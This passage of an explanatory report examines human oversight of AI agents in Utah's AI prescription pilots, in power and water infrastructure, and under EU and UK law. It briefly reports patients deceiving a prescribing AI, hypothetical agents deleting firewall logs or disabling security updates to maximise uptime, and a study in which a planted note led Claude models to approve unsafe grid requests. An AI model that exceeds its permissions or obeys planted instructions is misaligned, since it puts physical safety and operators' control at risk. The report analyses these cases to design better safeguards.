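With these changes, how much the AI can decide depends on the drug, which seems better than giving it the same freedom over an anticoagulant as over vitamin D. The changes also make the service less automatic for the patients most likely to be harmed.

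The minimum necessary standard wouldn't stop a physician's clinic from requesting a full record for a renewal, because a renewal is treatment. A sensible technical limit would still give the agent less than the whole chart. For metformin, the agent could receive the latest kidney results, diagnoses, current drugs and allergies, but not notes from a marriage counsellor. But a relevant fact may be somewhere unexpected, such as a discharge letter, so Doctronic would need clinicians to define what information the agent needs for each drug.

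### Early results and security findings

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents. Physicians were still authorising every renewal. Where they had disagreed with the AI, the risk ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". The page gives neither the number of patients nor the rate of disagreement, so the absence of serious incidents is hard to interpret. It also partly reflects the physicians' checks.

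An outside security team had tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that typical users were unlikely to come to harm, and that hard limits would prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The main concern is users who deceive the AI, for example by editing a photo of a label or lying about side effects to get a drug that a doctor would refuse. The drug list limits the harm this can cause, much as the invoice agent's permissions do. A patient who completely fools the AI still can't obtain an opioid, though she could get an unsuitable heart drug.

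The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. It had heard anecdotes about benefits such as support in several languages, service at any hour and more thorough medical histories.

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It is also only indirect evidence about renewals, because urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while the main danger in a renewal is a slow change that the patient hasn't noticed.

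### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla launched its one-year pilot on October 5, 2026. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can write a patient's first prescription. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, puts the starting price at $4.99 a month. Patients, who must be at least 18, verify their identity, complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The whole process takes about 15 minutes. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app scores the severity of a patient's acne and that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor.

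The AI can choose only treatments applied to the skin. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company's clinicians handle anything else. The AI therefore can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The limit works well because most mistakes with a cream cause irritation or weeks of ineffective treatment, and the patient can stop using it. The AI still depends on patients' truthful and complete answers, because a face scan can't reveal a pregnancy or an allergy.

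ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the conditions for loosening review. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. During the second stage, physicians review cases at least weekly, so a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone checks. That delay is probably acceptable for acne, but it is a bigger concern in Doctronic's second stage, where the drug could be an anticoagulant.

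### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The 3/*n* limit that applies to a refund agent's incident-free record applies here too, and it is simple to derive. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit, at 95% confidence, is the error rate that makes this probability 5%:

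*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If there are no errors in 100 patients' prescriptions, it gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. The true rate might be far lower, even zero, but at 3%, 10,000 people receiving one prescription each would get 300 wrong prescriptions.

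The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one patient would have a problem that affects one in 1,000.

| Patients, all without a problem | Highest compatible rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 71% |

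The first stage can therefore reveal a common fault, such as mistaking another skin condition for acne, but it will probably miss a rare reaction. Nolla's requirement of no serious adverse events is easy to meet with 100 patients, even if one patient in 1,000 would have one.

Nolla can also advance if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, since it needs only 95% agreement. The true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, since dermatologists often prefer different creams for the same patient. The state would learn more if it graded each disagreement by its potential harm, as it does for Doctronic.

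The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). For example, if reviewers catch 60% of errors and find none in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Two physicians should catch more errors than one would, but they see the same photos and answers, so both will miss whatever the patient left out. Physicians also habitually override drug alerts, and could become just as quick to approve an AI's routine prescriptions. To test for this, Nolla could have one physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

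For Doctronic, the mix of drugs matters as much as the total. If ten of the first 250 patients took drugs to prevent blood clots and all ten renewals were correct, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%, which the pooled figure of 1.2% would not show. (The 26% comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

Fadul said Nolla had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. If these cases were realistic and independently judged, they would reduce the uncertainty much more than the first 100 patients, but KSL doesn't report an error rate for them. Fadul described the first stage as a chance to run the system live. That is a reasonable purpose for such a small group because it can expose problems that stored cases wouldn't, such as patients who take bad photos or misunderstand a question. But four weeks is too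 short to show whether a treatment works, because acne creams often take two or three months to have their full effect.

Later sampling will also miss some errors. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may cancel her subscription instead of reporting the problem.

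### Who answers for a harmful prescription

Both agreements leave patients free to sue the company. But when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement.

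Nolla's agreement, made five months later, addressed this in advance. It prohibits the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, and requires it to submit its user terms for review before launch (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nolla may not sell patients' data and may share it only for listed reasons, such as filling a prescription, reporting to the state or following a patient's explicit instruction.

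Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for AI. The policy could ensure that an injured patient is compensated, but only if a court finds somebody liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says courts haven't worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

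A prescription needs a named prescriber, and Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician who only lends a name to the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient. This avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, since the state won't blame a doctor for a decision the AI made. But the name on the bottle may then belong to someone who never saw the case and whom the licensing division won't hold accountable for it. The company has to take responsibility instead, which is why its disclaimers mattered so much.

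### Physicians' objections and the case for access

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on Utah to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board argued that each refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for years. It also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

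The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that the AI must assess each patient, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The last point was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, when most patients will get their drugs without a physician's approval.

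The state has since involved the licensing board more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state and the board have set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. Doctronic could require a recent reading from the pharmacy first, but that would make renewals less convenient. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the American Medical Association also urged caution and wants clinicians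 to remain central to prescribing.

The companies and the state argue that without AI, patients would often have no doctor at all. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. Fadul argues that if AI handled basic acne, dermatologists would have more time for melanoma.

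The state also cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100–300 billion. These figures show that the problem is serious, but they don't measure how much of it faster renewals could solve. People also stop taking drugs because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford them.

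Whether the pilots help therefore depends on who uses them. An AI renewal is probably better than none for a patient who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure pills, but it leaves a patient worse off if she would otherwise have seen her doctor, who would have noticed her failing kidneys. The state acknowledges that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from other patients. Doctronic could learn a good deal about this by asking each patient what they would have done without the service and by following up with those who were refused.

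Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but warns of scope creep, in which approval of one use of AI soon leads to many more. Utah has already approved a third company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, and Doctronic is in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Its founders hope to issue new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, for low-risk conditions. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul wants to treat acne patients as young as 13. Each of these would need its own evidence. For example, a clean record with acne creams would be almost no evidence that AI can safely prescribe contraceptive pills, some of which raise the risk of blood clots.

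## Power, water and other critical infrastructure

Some mistakes in running critical infrastructure can't be undone, such as supplying unsafe water that customers then drink. Power companies, waterworks and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. Security agencies advise against letting AI control this equipment without a person involved. A company that uses an agent can back up human approval with simple devices that work the same way whatever the agent does.

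### Why physical equipment changes the problem

Railway could recover PocketOS's deleted database, but a burnt-out transformer may need replacing, and a large one can take more than a year to arrive.

Waiting for approval can be dangerous, because an overheating power line may fail before anyone responds. Stopping the equipment isn't always safe either. If a chlorine pump stopped whenever its software was uncertain, untreated water would reach people's homes. Engineers therefore have to decide what each process does while an approval is pending. A chlorine pump, for example, should usually keep running at its last safe setting.

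Access limits also work differently here. The invoice agent couldn't change a supplier's bank details because the company's systems checked its credential. Many older industrial controllers carry out any correctly formatted command without checking credentials. An agent that can connect to such a controller can in practice operate it, so access has to be limited at the network connection. The same weakness helps attackers, who are increasingly targeting these systems, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the water sector's security centre.

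### Joint advice on AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use a common scheme for sorting a company's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models, such as those that spot a failing generator from its vibrations, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

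The agencies prefer that the plant push this data out, so the AI system doesn't need a standing connection into the control network. When data has to reach the office network, they recommend a one-way transfer through a staging area that the company audits. Exported data still needs protection, because network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years, and pressure or flow readings can reveal how a plant operates.

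If the AI only makes recommendations, the agencies say engineers can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it adjusts the controls itself, they urge caution, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest bringing in a person, for example when a value crosses a safety threshold or based on readings from an alternative sensor. They advise limiting active control without a person involved, but don't rule it out.

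The agencies are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Safety here means preventing physical harm. The agencies warn that such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible facts. Under this advice, a language model could summarise a boiler's maintenance history but shouldn't decide whether the boiler is safe to restart. The line is less clear if an engineer relies on a summary that leaves out a cracked valve. The agencies also list false information given to decision-makers among the causes of unsafe conditions.

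Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the company should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before switching. This works only if staff can still run the plant themselves. The agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they depend on AI, and recommend training them to check its output against other instruments and their own senses. They also advise buyers to negotiate control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection.

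### Joint advice on AI agents

Six agencies that also worked on the 2025 advice wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers agents in any organisation, including critical infrastructure operators. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that would exclude most work in a grid control room.

The agencies nevertheless give detailed advice on high-impact actions, partly because an agent with a low-risk task can drift into riskier ones. In one example, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. Another agent, told to maximise a system's uptime, might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The second example is relevant to utilities because their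 main job is to keep services running.

To prevent such mistakes, the agencies recommend giving agents narrow permissions, using temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs. A person should approve an action in advance if an error would have serious consequences, as when an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

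The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and having a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. Using several agents may add little protection if they all rely on the same faulty sensor. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask for help when they are uncertain, which is sensible if the equipment they control, such as a pump, can keep running in the meantime.

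### Which duties bind a power company

Neither document is binding, and CISA and its partners describe all action under the 2025 advice as voluntary. But owners of the large power plants and transmission lines that make up North America's bulk grid also have binding duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for security, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them.

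Energy Central, an industry website, says almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. They still restrict what a utility can do with an agent. For important control systems, the utility has to record a reason for each network connection it permits and block the rest. It also has to authorise software changes on those systems, including installing an agent on a control-room server. People with access need training and background checks. A separate standard requires the operators who run the grid in real time to be certified.

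| Question | Joint advice | Binding standards for the bulk grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the agent reach? | Exported data, and only what its task needs | Only what the utility's documented access rules permit |
| Which actions need sign-off? | Those with a high impact or that are hard to reverse | Software changes on important systems, but no list of agents' actions |
| Who gives it? | A person the organisation makes responsible | The utility decides, but certified operators must staff the real-time desks |
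| Before or after the act? | Before, for high-impact actions | Before, for those software changes |
| Who answers for the result? | People remain responsible for physical safety | The utility, which can face fines |

Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A white paper published by NERC acknowledges that utilities considering new technology have to manage the risk of penalties as well as the risk to the grid. The risk of penalties probably makes them slower to adopt agents than the advice alone would.

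The standards mostly don't cover the local lines that deliver power to homes, and they don't apply to waterworks. US water law limits what can be in the water and requires larger utilities to assess their cyber risks, but it has no equally detailed rules on who can connect to a pump. Under the EU's AI Act, AI used as a safety component in supplying water or electricity counts as high-risk.

### An agent that proposes a chlorine dose

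Suppose a waterworks treats 400 cubic metres of river water an hour and adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Impurities normally use up 1.2 mg/L, leaving a residual of 0.8 mg/L to protect the water on its way to customers. US rules require the residual to be at least 0.2 mg/L when water leaves such a plant, though it may fall below that for up to four hours. After a warm week, impurities use up 1.5 mg/L, and the residual falls to 0.5 mg/L.

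1. The plant sends its sensor readings to the office network through a data diode. This device has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office side, so nothing can travel back.
2. An agent on the office network reads the sensor history, finds the fall in the residual, and proposes raising the dose to 2.3 mg/L.
3. An operator tests a water sample by hand, agrees with the proposal, and types 2.3 into the control system.
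4. An interlock, a separate controller with a few fixed rules, accepts any dose from 1.5 to 3.5 mg/L. It refuses other values and leaves the dose unchanged.

Typing the number is deliberately inconvenient. If the operator could approve the change by clicking a button in the agent's software, that software would need a connection into the plant, which an attacker might also use.

| What goes wrong | What stops it |
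| --- | --- |
| An attacker takes over the agent and tries to command the pump | The one-way link |
| The agent proposes 23 mg/L | The operator, or the interlock if the operator approves it |
| The operator means 2.3 mg/L but types 23 | The interlock |
| A dirty sensor leads the agent to propose 1.6 mg/L | The operator's test of the water |
| An attacker inside the plant's network sets the dose to 3.4 mg/L | Nothing, though the interlock prevents a higher dose |
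| The flow meter reads twice the true flow | Nothing |

The best reason to have an operator is that a dirty sensor can give a wrong reading. Suppose it shows a residual of 1.2 mg/L when the true figure is 0.5 mg/L. The agent proposes cutting the dose from 2.0 to 1.6 mg/L to bring the reading down to 0.8 mg/L. The interlock would accept this, but the true residual would fall to 0.1 mg/L, below the legal minimum. A narrower band might prevent the error, but it could also block a dose that the plant needs in winter, when the water is cleaner. The operator can catch the mistake only by testing the water, because the agent's chart shows the same wrong reading.

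The faulty flow meter gets past all three layers because the pump calculates how much chlorine to add from the dose and the flow:

*chlorine (grams per hour) = dose (mg/L) × flow (m³ per hour)*

At a setting of 2.3 mg/L and a flow of 400 m³ per hour, the pump should add 920 grams of chlorine an hour. If the flow meter wrongly reads 800 m³ per hour, the pump adds 1,840 grams, and the water gets 4.6 mg/L even though the setting is still 2.3. To catch this, the plant needs a second chlorine sensor on the treated water, with an alarm that doesn't depend on the flow meter.

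The interlock also has to be hard to change, because it provides much less protection if the agent, or anyone on the office network, can edit its limits. In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where a physical key switch had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming.

An incident in Oldsmar, Florida, shows why a fixed limit is useful. In February 2021 the sodium hydroxide setting at the city's waterworks rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator who was watching changed it back. The sheriff blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said an employee had made a mistake. An interlock could have blocked the setting in either case.

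### When approval is too slow

A common objection to human approval is that grids and cyberattacks move too fast for it. For grids, simple arithmetic supports this over short periods. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If a power station suddenly fails, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

*60 × P / (2E)* Hz per second

where *P* is the lost power in megawatts and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. Suppose a grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 megawatts. The frequency falls by 0.15 Hz per second, so without any response it would reach 59.5 Hz in just over three seconds. If the grid's equipment starts disconnecting customers at that point, nobody has time to read an approval request.

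In a power grid emergency, generators respond automatically, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. People still decide how this equipment responds, because engineers choose its settings in advance. The need for speed is also a poor argument for using a language model, which may take several seconds to answer. CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some control systems.

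Other decisions leave minutes or hours for human review. An operator who expects a line to overload that afternoon has time to review an agent's plan for shifting power to other lines. The hardest cases are in between. For example, Folkerth (2023) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and CIP* that machine learning could help grids respond to solar farms whose output changes quickly on a partly cloudy day.

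For these cases, an operator can approve a range of actions instead of each one. The operator might let an agent change a battery's output by up to 10 megawatts at a time and keep its charge between 30% and 80%. A simple controller at the battery would block any command outside those limits. The operator also has to limit the combined change across groups of batteries, because an agent that controls 40 of them could change total output by 400 megawatts at once while keeping each battery within its own limit.

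A simulation of the power grid can show whether a command to one device would overload a line elsewhere, which fixed limits on each device can't do. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a program that simulates each proposed command and releases it only if power lines and generators stay within their limits. On a small test network, 95% of the checks took less than half a millisecond. The program blocked all 421 unsafe commands in 500 simulated attacks, but this is weak evidence because Rafy used the same simulation to decide which commands were unsafe. When the lines could carry 20% less power than the simulation assumed, the program approved 30% of the unsafe commands.

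An attacker can exploit such errors by falsifying the data that both the agent and the check use. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this with requests to let solar panels send more power into a simulated local grid, which could push the voltage too high. When an attacker falsified the panels' data, a check that relied on the same data approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used readings from independent electricity meters approved 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. Attacks designed to fool the independent check got 20% of unsafe requests past it, even after Xia fixed a weakness they had exposed.

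Xia also gave Claude models access to the meters. The models often compared the data unprompted, but a planted note or an error in the grid's records led them to approve unsafe requests. A compulsory check outside the agent blocked nearly all of these requests. The results support the same design as the water plant case, in which the check is enforced outside the model and uses a measurement that the agent's data can't corrupt.

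The speed objection is stronger in cyber defence, because attackers are using AI to develop attacks faster and launch more of them, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in May. A defensive agent that waits an hour for approval to disconnect an infected laptop may be too late. But disconnecting the wrong computer at a power station could leave operators unable to see their equipment. Even a cautious shutdown can be expensive. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline stopped the largest US fuel pipeline for several days after ransomware hit its office systems.

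In July the agency advised starting with lower-risk uses of agents in cyber defence and keeping human approval for high-impact actions (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). A power company could let an agent isolate office laptops and block suspicious internet addresses for an hour without approval, since both actions are easy to reverse. The agent would need approval to disconnect anything between the control room and a power station. The company could also approve one larger step in advance, such as cutting the link between the office and plant networks, if it has tested that the plant runs safely without the office network.

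### What utilities use AI for

In most reported cases, utilities use AI for planning or advice. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. The grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use it in parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. An error in this work can waste money or delay a project, but engineers have time to find it before anything changes on the grid.

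Some tools are closer to live operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations during critical moments. The operators still decide, though they may have little time to question the advice. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time.

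Researchers have gone further with language models, but mostly in simulations. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of agents that correct problems such as overloads on standard test networks. The agents try each plan in a sandbox and can automatically undo changes. On a real grid, they could switch a line back on but couldn't undo any blackout in between. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a more limited assistant for control rooms. It can run only approved analysis tools, and an operator must approve any action with side effects. To prevent the model from inventing figures such as voltages, it can only refer to a calculated result, and the software inserts the number.

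AI already controls some industrial equipment directly, but well-known examples use specialised models built for narrow tasks. In 2018 Google described a system that adjusts the cooling in its data centres every five minutes. The local control system checks each instruction against safety limits, and operators can take over at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. These cases show that AI can run a well-defined process within fixed limits, but they provide little evidence about general-purpose agents that read emails and choose their own tools.

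Poor records are one obstacle to giving AI more authority. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Without good records, a utility will struggle to tell whether a bad decision came from the model, a faulty sensor or the operator who approved it. Regulators have started to take an interest. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York is auditing utilities' use of AI because of the risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

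## European and UK law on human oversight and automated decisions

Power companies and banks mostly decide for themselves which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. European Union law limits that choice in two situations. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, restricts the use of software alone to make important decisions about people. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this restriction.

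### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do:

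- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

This list doesn't include approving each action. An agent could comply while working alone all day, as long as someone could follow what it did and correct it in time. That may be enough for a mistaken loan refusal, since the lender can reopen the application. If nobody can reverse an action, effective oversight probably requires approval beforehand. The "safe state" also depends on the system, since a chlorine pump, for example, would have to keep running.

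A provider can also require human approval in its instructions. If the instructions require a person to approve every loan refusal, Article 26 obliges the lender to follow them.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is weak, because it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy this duty without changing anyone's behaviour. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which is more demanding but harder to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess this. An inspector can test whether the stop button works, but would need an experiment like Anthropic's planted commands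 to find out whether a tired reviewer would press it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on CCTV with a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's definition, which excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

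If two checkers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. The real figure would probably be higher because both see the same blurred picture. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it considers the check disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

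### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This should make it harder to create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes, because a company that gives its reviewers no time to think would not be giving them the necessary support.

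The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. An employer must inform workers before using such a system on them, and the deployer must tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

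Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. Unusually, the rule specifies both who must approve and a deadline for approval after the act.

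Article 26 requires the deployer to make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, which concerns the quality of the data more than access to it. The GDPR, rather than Article 26, sets the main limits on how much an agent can read.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Or its intended purpose may include a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, policing and essential services.

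| Field | High-risk uses | Uses probably outside the category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Assessing a company's credit, paying invoices, settling home-insurance claims |
| Healthcare | Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, prioritising emergency calls, and medical software that needs an outside assessment | Booking appointments |
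| Infrastructure | Safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Forecasting demand for long-term planning |

The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* identifies the high-risk uses of AI in finance. For healthcare, the European Commission distinguishes a system that decides who is eligible for a mammogram from one that only identifies people who may need preventive care. The chlorine agent is harder to classify. A bad dose could harm people, which suggests the agent is a safety component, but the waterworks could argue that the operator and the interlock are what protect people.

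Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The European Commission explains that a provider can claim an exemption for some limited tasks, such as preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. The human's role can help show that a task is preparatory, but requiring human involvement isn't enough on its own.

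The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent collect documents, another calculate a score and a third draft the refusal. This is a legal counterpart to Parisel's composition problem.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

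| Systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. So in December 2026, neither article yet binds a lender that uses an agent to assess borrowers.

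One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and most of the others were still unfinished.

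The classification guidelines were also still a draft in May, and even once final, they won't be binding. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an agent that finds events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests, which would not qualify.

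An organisation can make such a decision automatically if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to special category data, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation.

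In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

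The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, while the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

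The judgment could apply to companies that sell agents. Suppose a software company's agent scores loan applicants for 30 lenders, and the lenders refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The software company may be making automated decisions under Article 22 even though it never sends a refusal. The Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so companies can't settle the question by having staff overturn, say, 5% of recommendations.

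In February 2025 the Court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. This could be difficult for a lender whose agent runs on a language model, since the explanation the model generates for a refusal may be wrong. The lender would need reliable records of what the agent read and which rules it applied.

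### A clerk who almost always agrees

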